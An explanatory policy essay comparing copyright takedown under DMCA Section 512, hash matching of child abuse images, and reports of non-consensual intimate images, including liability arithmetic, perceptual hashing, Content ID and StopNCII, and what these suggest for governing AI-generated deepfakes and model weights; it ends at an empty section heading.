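# Copyright takedown, harm-based removal and what AI governance can borrow

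## The three removal systems and the question they raise

Websites that carry material from the public also remove some of it, usually after someone complains that it is unlawful. The speed of removal depends heavily on the kind of wrong alleged. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X (formerly Twitter) and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks.

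That was only one site and a small batch of pictures. Still, people who write rules for AI have reason to want an explanation, because they too must get harmful images, and sometimes the programs that make them, off the internet.

A host is a service that stores or shows material supplied by others, such as a social network, a web hosting company or a site where developers share AI models. Notice and takedown is a procedure in which a host removes material after a complaint that meets set formal requirements. The best-known version in the United States covers copyright. Separate arrangements cover child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them.

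One photograph can show how the three removal systems work. A woman takes an intimate picture of herself and sends it to her boyfriend. After they separate, he posts it on a social network.

### Copyright notices

The woman took the picture herself, so she almost certainly owns the copyright and can complain on that ground, regardless of the nudity. Under Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US statute, a copyright owner or the owner's agent can send a notice to the person the host has appointed to receive complaints. She identifies her photograph, points to the copy on the site, gives her contact details and signs. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's guidance, *Section 512 of Title 17*, someone who is in a photograph but did not take it most likely cannot use this procedure. If the boyfriend had taken the picture, the copyright complaint would have been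 his to make.

The host mainly checks whether the notice is complete and whether it can find the file. It does not have to settle who owns the photograph before removing it. After the removal, the host tells the man who posted the photograph, and he can send a counter-notice, a formal reply that can lead to the photograph's return.

Compliance with the notice is voluntary, but a host that ignores it loses its safe harbor, the protection from liability that a host keeps only while it meets stated conditions. The woman could then try to hold the network responsible for her former boyfriend's infringement, which lawyers call secondary liability. She would have to register the copyright before suing, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court made such suits much harder to win. The sums at stake can still be large, because US copyright law provides for statutory damages, which a court can award without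 proof of actual loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) puts them at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

### Matching against known child abuse images

If the person in the photograph was under 18, the picture may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and possessing or distributing CSAM is a crime in the United States. Hosts, rather than the people pictured, file most of the reports in this system. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that makes them available to law enforcement. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only about 170,000 of the 21.3 million reports of suspected child exploitation that year came from members of the public, and about 5,700 came directly from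 a victim.

A host can find this material by hash matching, which compares a short code computed from a file with a list of codes of known unlawful files. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before they add its code to the list they share with companies. The host then has little to judge, since it only has to check whether a new upload's code is on the list. Amazon, for example, checks the pictures that customers store in Amazon Photos this way.

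Federal law requires a host to report child sexual abuse material once the host becomes aware of it, but not to search for it. The U.S. Code sets a fine of up to $850,000 for a very large provider's first knowing and wilful failure to report, but that fine does not apply to slow removal. The pressure to delete comes from the criminal law on distribution and from NCMEC, whose staff keep sending a host notices about particular images until the host deals with them. An adult can also use a free NCMEC service for pictures taken before she turned 18. NCMEC passes the hashes of those pictures to platforms that choose to take part.

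### Reports of intimate images

When everyone involved is an adult, the woman's real objection is that a picture of her body is public without her consent. Such pictures, whether real photographs or AI-generated fakes, are called non-consensual intimate images (NCII). She, or someone acting for her, reports the picture to the host, usually through a form the host designed.

The host's decision is harder here than in the other two systems, because nobody can tell by looking at a nude picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication. X allows consensual adult material, so nudity alone is not a reason to remove a picture there. In the X experiment, Qiwei and colleagues found that the company's form for non-consensual nudity asked for an official identity document. The copyright form asked instead for a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal acknowledgement.

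For years a host that did nothing with such a report risked very little. Its rules might have promised removal, but it alone decided how to apply them, and the victim had to plead her case to the company hosting the abuse. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as institutional betrayal, the further harm people suffer when an organisation they depend on fails them. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes current reporting systems for NCII as "opaque, inconsistent, and burdensome for survivors."

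Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove reported NCII within 48 hours. The Act is a federal statute, separate from NCMEC's Take It Down service. A victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

### Section 230 and its exception for intellectual property

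The woman is in a stronger legal position as the photographer than as the person photographed, largely because of Section 230, a 1996 US law. It bars courts from treating a host as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. She can sue the man who posted the picture, but a suit against the network for carrying it will usually fail. The law also protects hosts that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a host can generally keep a picture up or take it down with little legal risk.

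Section 230 protects platforms even against grave allegations. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case from November, the plaintiff argued that Meta had failed to ban sex traffickers from Instagram. The judges held that Section 230 barred the claim because deciding whether to review users' profiles is the sort of activity Congress meant to protect.

Congress also wrote in exceptions. One preserves "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so a copyright owner can sue a host where most other people cannot. Another preserves federal criminal law, so a host has no Section 230 defence if prosecutors charge it over CSAM, although most courts do not let victims use this exception to bring civil suits.

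An ordinary privacy claim fits neither exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes a New Hampshire trial court's ruling that Section 230 barred three privacy claims because they concerned personal rights, not property. Courts disagree about how to classify some claims, such as those under the state-law right of publicity, which lets people sue over the commercial use of their identity. But if the woman in the example wants to sue the network, it is clear enough that who took the picture matters more than who is in it.

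Section 230 covers only material that somebody else provided, a limit that will matter for AI. A company that creates unlawful material itself, or helps develop it, gets no protection for that material.

### What "fast" can mean

People who call one removal system faster than another may mean any of several measurements. The most obvious is time to removal, which is how long the material stays up after it is reported. This leaves out the days or months before the woman learns that the picture is online.

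Average time to removal can make a network look good even if it ignores most reports. Suppose a network receives 100 reports, deletes ten pictures within an hour and ignores the other ninety. Its average time to removal is under an hour. A network that deletes all 100 after five days has a far worse average but does far more good, and only the share of reported items removed shows this. In the X experiment, the copyright reports did well on both measures. X had removed none of the pictures reported for nudity by the end of the study, so they had no time to removal, and an average over removed pictures would have left them out.

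A removed picture may also come back. Lawyers and platform staff use the term staydown for a duty or practice of keeping removed material from being uploaded again. A notice that points to one web address does not prevent new uploads. When Qiwei and colleagues tested this on X before their main study, they found that a copyright report on one copy of an image left an identical copy in place, even when the same account had posted both. The U.S. Copyright Office says that people see their work again after a successful notice mainly because someone has uploaded a new copy or filed a counter-notice. The woman's former boyfriend could repost the photograph within minutes, and she would have to start again.

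With hash matching, the host can stop a known file as it arrives, in which case nobody sends a report and there is no time to removal to record. A table that ranks the three systems by hours would therefore leave out what may be the most useful thing hash matching does.

### A model's outputs and its weights

So far the woman's picture has been a photograph. Now suppose her former boyfriend has only a holiday snapshot of her and uses an AI image generator to turn it into a fake nude. There are now two quite different things to complain about.

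The fake is a model output, which means text, an image, audio or video that an AI model generates. Once he posts it on a social network, it is a file like any other there, and the woman can report it as NCII. If a company runs the generator as an online service, she might also ask that company to stop making pictures of her.

The generator runs on its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers as it processes a very large collection of examples. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, and their customers see only the outputs. Others publish the file, and anyone who downloads it can run the model at home and alter it, including by removing safeguards. A site that offers the file for download is a host, just as the social network is a host for the picture, so someone could send it a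 notice requesting that it remove the weights.

Each notice would have a limited effect. If the social network deletes the fake, the generator still works, and the man can make another picture with a different hash. If the model-sharing site deletes the weights, nobody can download them from that site any more, but the man keeps his copy, and the fake stays wherever he posted it. People who used the model for lawful purposes also lose access. The weights usually contain no picture of the woman that a moderator could open and look at, so her complaint would concern what someone can do with the file.

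### Four explanations

Writers on removal disagree about why some of it is fast, and the disagreement shapes what they would have AI governance copy.

Many attribute fast removal to liability, because a host acts quickly when leaving material up could cost it a great deal in court. Others think the deciding factor is recognition, since a computer can spot a known file at once and nobody has to decide again whether it is unlawful. More sceptical observers think hosts are quick because they do not check, and so remove lawful material too. Some think removal comes too late however quick it is, because the harm begins as soon as people see an image and a generator can always make another. They therefore think governments should regulate the makers of the tools.

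## The view that legal liability makes removal fast

The simplest explanation of the X experiment is that a copyright owner could sue the company, while a woman reporting a nude picture of herself could not. Qiwei and colleagues read their results this way. They call the DMCA "a federal law that platforms must comply with", whereas X wrote its own nudity policy and answers to no outside body for how it applies it. They want a statute on intimate images so that victims no longer depend on "platform goodwill". Their experiment can't settle the point alone, because the copyright message was also longer and the two forms asked for different information.

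Critics of Section 230 reach the same conclusion from the host's incentives. A social network earns advertising money from whatever people look at, including abuse, but because of Section 230 it rarely pays for the harm. The critics call this a moral hazard, meaning that one party takes a risk and another bears the loss. Victims who can't credibly threaten to sue also have no bargaining power.

Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, gives the fullest account of how liability changes a host's behaviour. The safe harbors, he writes, "create strong incentives, but they are not commands", so it is not quite accurate to say that platforms "must comply". Almost every host relies on them anyway, because ordinary copyright law is so uncertain. In the 1990s one court held the operator of an online bulletin board liable for Playboy pictures on its system, while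 another refused to hold an internet provider liable for copies that its computers made automatically. Congress feared that online services would face "crippling financial liability", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, and in 1998 it offered them protection in return for prompt removal.

Sag thinks this bargain made hosts careless before a notice arrives and quick to act after one. A broadcaster checks the rights to a song before it airs a programme, because a copyright claim could be ruinous. When a user posted a karaoke version of a Taylor Swift song on YouTube in 2014, probably nobody at the company considered the copyright, and Section 512 gave them no reason to. He says hosts give just as little thought to the notices they receive.

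### Section 512(c), step by step

Section 512(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* covers services that store material for their users. To be protected under it, a host must appoint an agent to receive notices, publish the agent's contact details on its site and give them to the Copyright Office, which keeps a public directory of agents.

The copyright owner then writes to the agent. A valid notice contains substantially the following:

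1. the signature of the owner or of someone authorised to act for the owner;
2. the name or description of the copyrighted work;
3. the material complained of, with enough information for the host to find it;
4. the sender's contact details;
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits this use;
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

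The sender doesn't have to prove any of this. The penalty for perjury applies only to the claim to act for the owner, and the sender needn't say whether the copyright is registered.

If a notice falls well short of the listed requirements, a court can't use it as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. But if the notice at least identifies the work, the copy and the sender, the host can rely on the defect only if it promptly tries to contact the sender or takes other reasonable steps to help complete the notice. Before their main experiment, Qiwei and colleagues sent X a short copyright message. X left the picture up and asked for more information, so they wrote a fuller message.

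Once a host has a valid notice, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. Congress did not specify how many hours that allows. A cautious host has to guess how much delay a judge would accept, and it could lose the safe harbor if it guesses wrong, so the vagueness probably encourages speed.

A host can also lose protection over an item that nobody has reported if it actually knows that the item infringes, or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, and doesn't remove it expeditiously. Lawyers call the second kind of awareness "red flag" knowledge. Courts have read both kinds narrowly, as Sag shows with the media company Viacom's 2007 suit against YouTube, which sought $1 billion over 63,497 clips. Surveys from the time suggested that between half and three-quarters of the material YouTube streamed was infringing, and one of the founders had proposed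 in an email that they leave a CNN clip up until CNN's lawyers wrote to them. A federal appeals court still held in 2012 that only knowledge of specific infringing items counts, and YouTube eventually won. A host therefore has a strong reason to act once it knows about an item and an equally strong reason not to find out, although deliberately avoiding knowledge of a specific item counts as knowing.

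The host must also not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, and it must adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The repeat-infringer rule applies to the whole service, so a host that neglects it can lose protection even if it answered every notice on time. Courts have not required a rule as strict as three strikes, but one appeals court thought a jury could find that AOL had failed to carry out its policy. The repeat-infringer rule may explain why, in the X experiment, X temporarily suspended all five accounts that had posted the pictures in the copyright group but did nothing to the five accounts in the nudity group.

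Finally, Section 512 protects a host from liability for removing material in good faith after a claim of infringement, even if the claim turns out to be wrong, provided that the host tells the user and respects a counter-notice. The host therefore takes almost no legal risk by removing the material, but could be liable for leaving it up.

Cotropia and Gibson (2026) point out in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that Section 512 does not itself define liability. If a host misses one of the section's steps, a court would still have to decide whether the host is liable under ordinary copyright law.

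### What a host stands to lose

Section 504(c) of the same title, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, sets the amount at risk. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work. The ceiling rises to $150,000 for proven wilful infringement, and the floor falls to $200 for an infringer who proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing. The award depends on the number of works, not the number of copies, so a thousand copies of one photograph on one host lead to one award. A court must give at least the minimum for each separate work, according to a legislative note on govinfo, the US government's site for official documents.

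Awards tend to be near the bottom of the range. *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act* (Brady, Germano and Sprigman, 2022) covers 277 awards that courts made in contested cases between January 2009 and May 2020. The most common amount was $750 per work, and more than half the awards were under $6,000. The median was $3,000 for infringement that was not wilful and $10,000 for wilful infringement. But nearly a fifth of awards exceeded $30,000, and $150,000 was one of the five most common amounts. Copyright owners can therefore point to the possibility of a very large award when negotiating a settlement.

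With these figures one can work out what a host would do if it cared only about money. Let V be what an item is worth to the host, p the chance that the host ends up paying damages if it leaves the item up, and D the damages. Then:

**keep the item only if V > p × D**

Suppose a photo agency reports 1,000 registered photographs, and each would earn the host $1 in advertising if it stayed up. Suppose also that a host that ignores the notice has a 1 in 100 chance of having to pay damages. At the statutory minimum of $750 per photograph, keeping the batch up would earn $1,000 but cost $7,500 in expectation, so the host removes it. Damages would probably exceed the minimum, because a host that ignored a notice would struggle to show that its conduct wasn't wilful. At Brady and colleagues' median for wilful infringement, $10,000 per photograph, the expected cost is $100,000.

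Now suppose that 1,000 women report intimate pictures to the same host before 2026. Each picture again earns $1, and a court would award each woman the same $10,000, so only the chance of paying changes. If one woman in 1,000 sues, and one such suit in 1,000 gets past Section 230 and succeeds, the chance is one in a million for each picture. The expected cost is one cent a picture, or $10 for all 1,000, so the host keeps them up.

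| Reported items | Damages per item | Chance of paying | Expected cost per item | Expected cost of 1,000 | Revenue from 1,000 | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered photographs, statutory minimum | $750 | 1 in 100 | $7.50 | $7,500 | $1,000 | remove |
| Registered photographs, median wilful award | $10,000 | 1 in 100 | $100 | $100,000 | $1,000 | remove |
| Registered photographs, statutory maximum | $150,000 | 1 in 100 | $1,500 | $1,500,000 | $1,000 | remove |
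| Intimate images under Section 230 | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $10 | $1,000 | keep |
| Intimate images, very large award | $500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $500 | $1,000 | keep |

The advertising revenue and the probabilities are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. With damages of $10,000, the chance of having to pay them would need to fall below 1 in 10,000 before the host gained by leaving a copyright item up. For the intimate images, even an award of $500,000 leaves the host better off doing nothing, because Section 230 blocks nearly every suit. While it does, larger damages hardly help victims.

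The calculation understates the pressure on the host in the copyright case. One agency would sue over all 1,000 photographs at once, so the host would usually pay nothing but occasionally owe damages for every photograph. The total would be $750,000 at the minimum and $10 million at the median for wilful infringement. A small company might not survive that, so it would be sensible to remove the photographs even if the odds looked good.

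Handling costs widen the gap further. A clerk can check a copyright notice against the six required items. For a report of an intimate image, the host has to decide whether the woman consented, which might cost several dollars. If the expected cost of ignoring the report is one cent, the host saves money by not reading it.

The formula leaves out every motive other than damages and revenue. Several large networks banned non-consensual nudity while Section 230 protected them, partly because users, campaigners and advertisers objected. If leaving a picture up would cost a network $2 in lost advertising, it should remove the picture whether or not anyone can sue. Supporters of the liability view can accept this, but they would add that a host can drop a voluntary rule, or stop enforcing it, whenever complaints die down.

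A more serious gap is that the formula predicts whether a host removes an item but not when. Liability can explain speed only if the host's chance of having to pay grows with each day of delay. Under Section 512 it plausibly does, since a judge is more likely to excuse a delay of one day than one of three weeks. Under Section 230 the chance was about the same on the first day as on the hundredth, so the host had no legal reason to hurry.

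### Using copyright to remove intimate images

If the two kinds of complaint have such different consequences for the host, a victim who took the picture herself should complain as its copyright owner. Levendowski (2014) recommended this in *Using Copyright to Combat Revenge Porn* because copyright law already gave victims a way to get pictures removed, the power to sue uploaders and websites, and the threat of money damages, without any change to Section 230. She relied on a survey of 864 victims in which more than 80 per cent of the images were selfies, so the victim would usually own the copyright. She also had little faith in criminal law because the police were often not interested, according to The Regulatory Review's *Can Copyright Law Protect Revenge Porn Victims?* (2014).

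Derek Bambauer went further, in an article whose abstract the legal blog Barnold Law (2013) reprinted. He thinks intimate pictures made by consenting partners have social value and that fear of exposure discourages people from making them. On that argument, copyright should protect such pictures more strongly, for much the same reason it protects films and novels.

Other scholars find the tactic awkward. Copyright is supposed to protect authors' income, but Andrew Gilden observes that people increasingly use it to defend privacy, sexual autonomy and reputation. He calls this "a growing contradiction at the core of copyright law" (quoted in Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Law of One's Own*). One reason to worry, which Smith (2021) gives in *Weaponizing Copyright*, is that people also use copyright to silence criticism. Anyone who can claim to own a picture can use the tactic, including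 people with worse motives than a victim of abuse.

The tactic has practical limits for the woman whose former boyfriend posted her picture, even if she took it herself. She must find every site that carries the picture, which Benedick (2018) calls "a difficult if not impossible task". Each notice requires her legal name and contact details, and the host may pass them to the man who posted the picture. X did this in the experiment, emailing the full copyright report to each suspended account. Disclosing those details could do more harm than the picture to someone hiding from an abusive former partner.

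The legal scholars Aislinn O'Connell and Ksenia Bakina, quoted by Qiwei and colleagues, warn that a takedown notice may also draw attention to the images and encourage people to upload them elsewhere. Sites outside the United States may ignore the notice because their operators aren't worried about an American lawsuit.

She would probably not receive statutory damages in federal court either. As Brady and colleagues explain, the owner of an unpublished work must have registered it before the infringement began, and few people register the pictures they send to a partner. She would instead have to prove an actual loss, and a private photograph earns no licensing fees. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that Congress created in 2020, can award up to $7,500 for a work that the owner did not register in time.

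The liability view doesn't easily explain this, because ignoring her notice would cost the host almost nothing on average. The likely explanation is that the host can't tell her notice from a film studio's. Suppose only one notice in 20 concerns a registered work, and ignoring such a notice carries a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10,000. Ignoring the average notice then has an expected cost of $5, while keeping the item up earns $1. Looking up each registration would cost more than deleting the picture, so the host deletes the item named in any notice that has the proper form. The woman benefits because studios and record companies have made hosts afraid of lawsuits.

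The tactic fits deepfakes least well. If the man made the nude with an AI generator, she didn't take the picture and has no obvious work to name in the notice. The picture may have no copyright owner. Qiwei and colleagues describe the law on AI copyright and on removing deepfakes as "nascent or nonexistent". In the X experiment, the researchers claimed copyright in AI-generated pictures, and X still removed them. But a victim who reads the form carefully might decide that she couldn't honestly sign it.

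### What the view predicts

If liability determines how fast hosts remove content, copyright removal should slow down when hosts become harder to sue, and removal of intimate images should speed up when hosts can be punished for delay. Both legal changes came in 2026, the first with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony* and the second with the removal duty in the Take It Down Act.

In the copyright example, with damages at the median wilful award, the host's expected cost of keeping a photograph is 100 times what the photograph earns. Even if courts cut the host's chance of paying by 90 per cent, it would still remove the picture. A moderate fall in liability might therefore have no visible effect on removal, and unchanged behaviour would not refute the view that liability makes removal fast. Only a very large fall should change what hosts do, and Cotropia and Gibson think *Cox* leaves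 open how far it protects hosts that have received a specific notice.

The host's expected cost of leaving an intimate image up is a hundredth of what the picture earns, so it is far from having a financial reason to remove it. A new penalty could still change that fairly easily. If the host expected to pay in one of every 1,000 cases it ignored, any penalty above $1,000 per picture would make removal cheaper.

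If liability speeds up removal, the change should also be limited to the complaints and companies that the law covers. A host that starts removing intimate images within two days because of a new penalty should not get faster at handling defamation complaints, because Section 230 still protects it there. A host beyond the reach of US courts should not change at all. If a company got faster at handling every kind of complaint at once, better software or more staff would be the likelier cause.

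The prediction about intimate images is a better test than the one about copyright, because habit could keep copyright removal fast for some time after the legal threat had weakened. A host that has spent 25 years building a copyright department won't dismantle it immediately after a court ruling. Hosts had much less of a routine for intimate images, so habit could not explain it if they began removing those images quickly just as the penalty took effect.

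## The view that recognisable files make removal fast

A host that fears a lawsuit still has to work out which files are unlawful. On the recognition view, this decision causes most of the delay, and removal is fast when somebody has already made it.

Child sexual abuse material is the best evidence that recognisable files make removal fast. A host can refuse a known file during the upload, whereas a copyright owner has to find a copy before sending a notice.

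Hash matching saves the most time on files that keep reappearing. By NCMEC's count, pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the reports it receives. A moderator who spent a minute on each would need almost 12 years of full-time work. With hashes, analysts look at each distinct picture a few times and software handles the copies.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash changes completely if anything in the file changes. MD5, a common one, turns a file of any size into a 128-bit hash. Two different files almost never get the same hash by accident. But websites routinely recompress pictures, and a recompressed copy has a different hash even if it looks identical.

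A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, shrinks a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values and calculates 256 numbers that describe its broad patterns of light and dark. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0s. Recompression hardly affects these patterns, so only a few bits change.

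Software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their hashes differ. The codes 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in two positions. The host chooses a threshold and treats two pictures as a match if the count is at or below it. A common threshold for PDQ is 31 of the 256 bits.

Suppose that each of the 256 bits in the hashes of two unrelated pictures is as likely to differ as to agree, independently of the others. The hashes would then differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A difference of only 31 bits is about 12 standard deviations below that average, and the chance of a pair that close is about 1 in 10³⁷. A host that compared a billion uploads a day with 12.1 million listed hashes would make about 12 quadrillion comparisons daily and still practically never see a false match.

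Many photographs have a bright sky above dark ground or a face in the middle, and screenshots of text look much alike at 64 by 64 pixels. Coin tosses are independent, but two real pictures that agree in one bit are more likely to agree in others. The table shows how much this could matter if the bits came in groups that always flipped together.

| Behaviour of the 256 bits | Standard deviation | Chance that two unrelated pictures match | False matches at 12 quadrillion comparisons a day |
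|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 8 | 1 in 10³⁷ | practically none |
| Locked in pairs | 11.3 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ | one every five years |
| Locked in fours | 16 | 1 in 26 billion | about 460,000 a day |

The groups are hypothetical, and the dependence in real pictures is less regular. But unrelated pictures differ in 128 bits on average in every row, so a host can't predict how many false matches to expect from that average or from the length of the hash. It has to measure them on its own uploads.

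A higher matching threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, advises hosts in its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) on how much of the matched material their staff should look at.

Mistakes on the list are a separate problem. If an analyst adds a lawful picture by accident, every host that uses the list will block it, even though the software is working correctly.

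### The route from an analyst to a blocked upload

Two non-profit bodies, NCMEC and the British Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), supply many of the hashes for child sexual abuse material. The IWF searches the web itself and also takes reports from the public, police and companies. According to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, its staff assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained or led to abuse material. Nearly a third of the reports were not confirmed, which is a good reason to have someone check material before its hash goes on a list. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025. It also contributes hashes to NCMEC's sharing platform, as described in the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*.

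In the United States, companies send suspect files to NCMEC with their reports. NCMEC's analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, recording details such as the apparent age of the child. Once they have labelled a file, software recognises it in later reports, so the analysts can turn to material that may show a child who is still in danger. Only 48 per cent of the 29.4 million images and 28 per cent of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique.

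By the end of 2025 NCMEC's list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to receive it. When one of them finds a match among its uploads, it can block the file, close the account and report the match to NCMEC through the CyberTipline. NCMEC then passes the report to the police.

Seventy-eight companies is a small number compared with the more than 2,000 that have registered to send reports. Some of the others may get hashes elsewhere, and a few very large companies handle a large share of the world's uploads, so coverage is better than it looks. Still, a free list of known files doesn't ensure that hosts check for them.

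CyberTipline reports are just as concentrated. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of them in 2025. Meta alone sent over 84 per cent in every year from 2019 to 2023 (Grimm, 2024, *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*), while Apple sent 267 reports in 2023. The gap probably has more to do with which companies search for the material than with where it is.

The totals also don't show how many uploads a host stopped. Over 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse images in AI training data. Those reports contained nothing that police could use to find an offender or a victim.

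When a file gets past the matching, removal is much slower. NCMEC sent hosts more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and the average time to removal was 2.6 days. X took at most 25 hours to act on the 25 copyright reports in the experiment by Qiwei and colleagues. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the experiment was small and some of NCMEC's notices concern text or pictures that may be legal. Even so, they suggest that matching files against the list is what makes removal fast, because material on the same horrible subject comes down more slowly when a person has to write to the host.

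Europe came close to testing this in December 2020, when EU privacy rules began to prevent messaging services from voluntarily scanning for abuse material. Distributing the material remained just as illegal, but reports about EU countries fell by about 58 per cent until a temporary exemption let the scanning resume, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026. Fewer reports don't necessarily mean that more pictures stayed online, but they show that hosts find much less when they can't match files.

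### Why US law does not order hosts to search

American law lets hosts decide whether to search, partly because requiring them to search could undermine later prosecutions. Given the results above, a legislator might still want to make hash matching compulsory.

The US Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which normally needs a warrant to go through someone's private files. It doesn't restrict a company that chooses to scan its own service. But if the government compels the scan, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. Each scan would then be a search without a warrant, and a defendant could ask the judge to exclude what the company found.

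The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn believes the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made this mistake. The FTC and the state of Utah accused Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, of hosting thousands of items of CSAM and NCII while telling users it prohibited them. Aylo settled, and in September 2025 a federal judge approved an order that requires it to monitor for such material. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025), Pfefferkorn argues that people caught by Aylo's scans can now say that the government ordered the search. Prosecutors might answer that Aylo agreed to the order, and the courts would have to decide whether that matters.

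A host can still delete a file that the Fourth Amendment keeps out of evidence, so a search mandate would probably speed up removal. But some of the people who uploaded the files would go free, and hardly anyone who wants faster removal would accept that.

The constitutional obstacle is American. In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom's rules extend hash matching for child abuse images to more services, including pornography sites, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

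### YouTube's Content ID

Copyright owners have a matching system too, and on YouTube it handles far more claims than notices do. YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year Viacom sued it. Rights holders supply reference copies of their songs or films, and YouTube's software compares every upload with them. Each rights holder chooses in advance whether to block a matching video, track its viewing figures, or leave it up and take the advertising money.

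*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites YouTube's figure of roughly 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed only 0.51 per cent of them, or nearly 13 million, and 67 per cent of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour. Nearly all claims are automated. In 2024, rights holders flagged 0.31 per cent of 2.2 billion claims by hand, and Content ID accounted for 99.43 per cent of all copyright actions on the site, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

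Although these figures are often taken as evidence of fast copyright removal, in over 90 per cent of cases the rights holder leaves the video up and collects the revenue. Content ID is therefore mostly an automatic licensing system, which partly explains why YouTube and the record companies both accept it. Nothing comparable is available for intimate images, because the woman in the photograph wants it removed rather than a share of the advertising revenue.

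She couldn't use Content ID anyway. YouTube reserves it for owners with large catalogues, and only 7,626 organisations have access. Everyone else has to use a go-between or send individual removal requests, which YouTube handles separately.

Arnórsson and colleagues also tested Content ID by uploading music whose copyright status they had already established. It usually identified the right piece of music, but it also flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone. One test set consisted of classical compositions that were out of copyright, in openly licensed recordings that YouTube's own policy excludes from claims. YouTube takes the rights holder's word on ownership and doesn't ask when the copyright expires.

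Content ID also missed works, flagging about 90 per cent of those from the three major record groups but only about half of those from other labels. Some small labels may have chosen not to take part. The software cannot identify a song that nobody has registered, even if a listener would recognise it.

Registration isn't always enough either. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reported that in 2025 an outside researcher found pirated films and programmes on YouTube with over 250 million views in total. More than 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* there. YouTube's spokesman replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but that figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

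### Hashes that the person in the picture makes

The woman whose former boyfriend has her photograph can use hash matching before he posts anything, using StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL runs through its Revenge Porn Helpline. According to the service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, she must be the person in the picture, must have been an adult when it was taken, and must appear in it nude, semi-nude or engaged in a sexual act. She must also still have the file.

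She selects the picture on her phone or computer, which calculates the hash itself. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which passes it to participating companies, so nobody at the charity sees the picture. If her former boyfriend tries to post it on one of those companies' sites, the site can recognise it. She doesn't have to search for copies or disclose her name, as she would with a copyright notice.

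UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that by November 2025 people had used StopNCII to protect 2 million images in more than 785,000 cases. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* lists the partners about a year earlier as Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, Pornhub, OnlyFans, RedGIFs, Microsoft Bing, Niantic and Playhouse. Bluesky and F2F.com have joined since. Google has said it will use the hashes to remove pictures from its search results, according to the news site techyes. The consumer site Techlicious also lists X, but neither of the charity's two announcements names it.

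NCMEC's Take It Down service works in much the same way for pictures of people under 18. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. Its first partners were Facebook, Instagram, Yubo, Pornhub and OnlyFans, according to Fox Business' *Facebook, Instagram backing new 'Take It Down' platform for minors*. The companies have agreed to scan only their "public or unencrypted platforms", according to NCMEC's *Participating Online Platforms*. If the former boyfriend sends the photograph to his friends in an encrypted chat, the host can't see the file to check it for a match.

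Videos are harder to protect than photographs. StopNCII uses PDQ for images but MD5 for videos, so a video no longer matches once a website recompresses it.

### Consent, licences and the limits of a match

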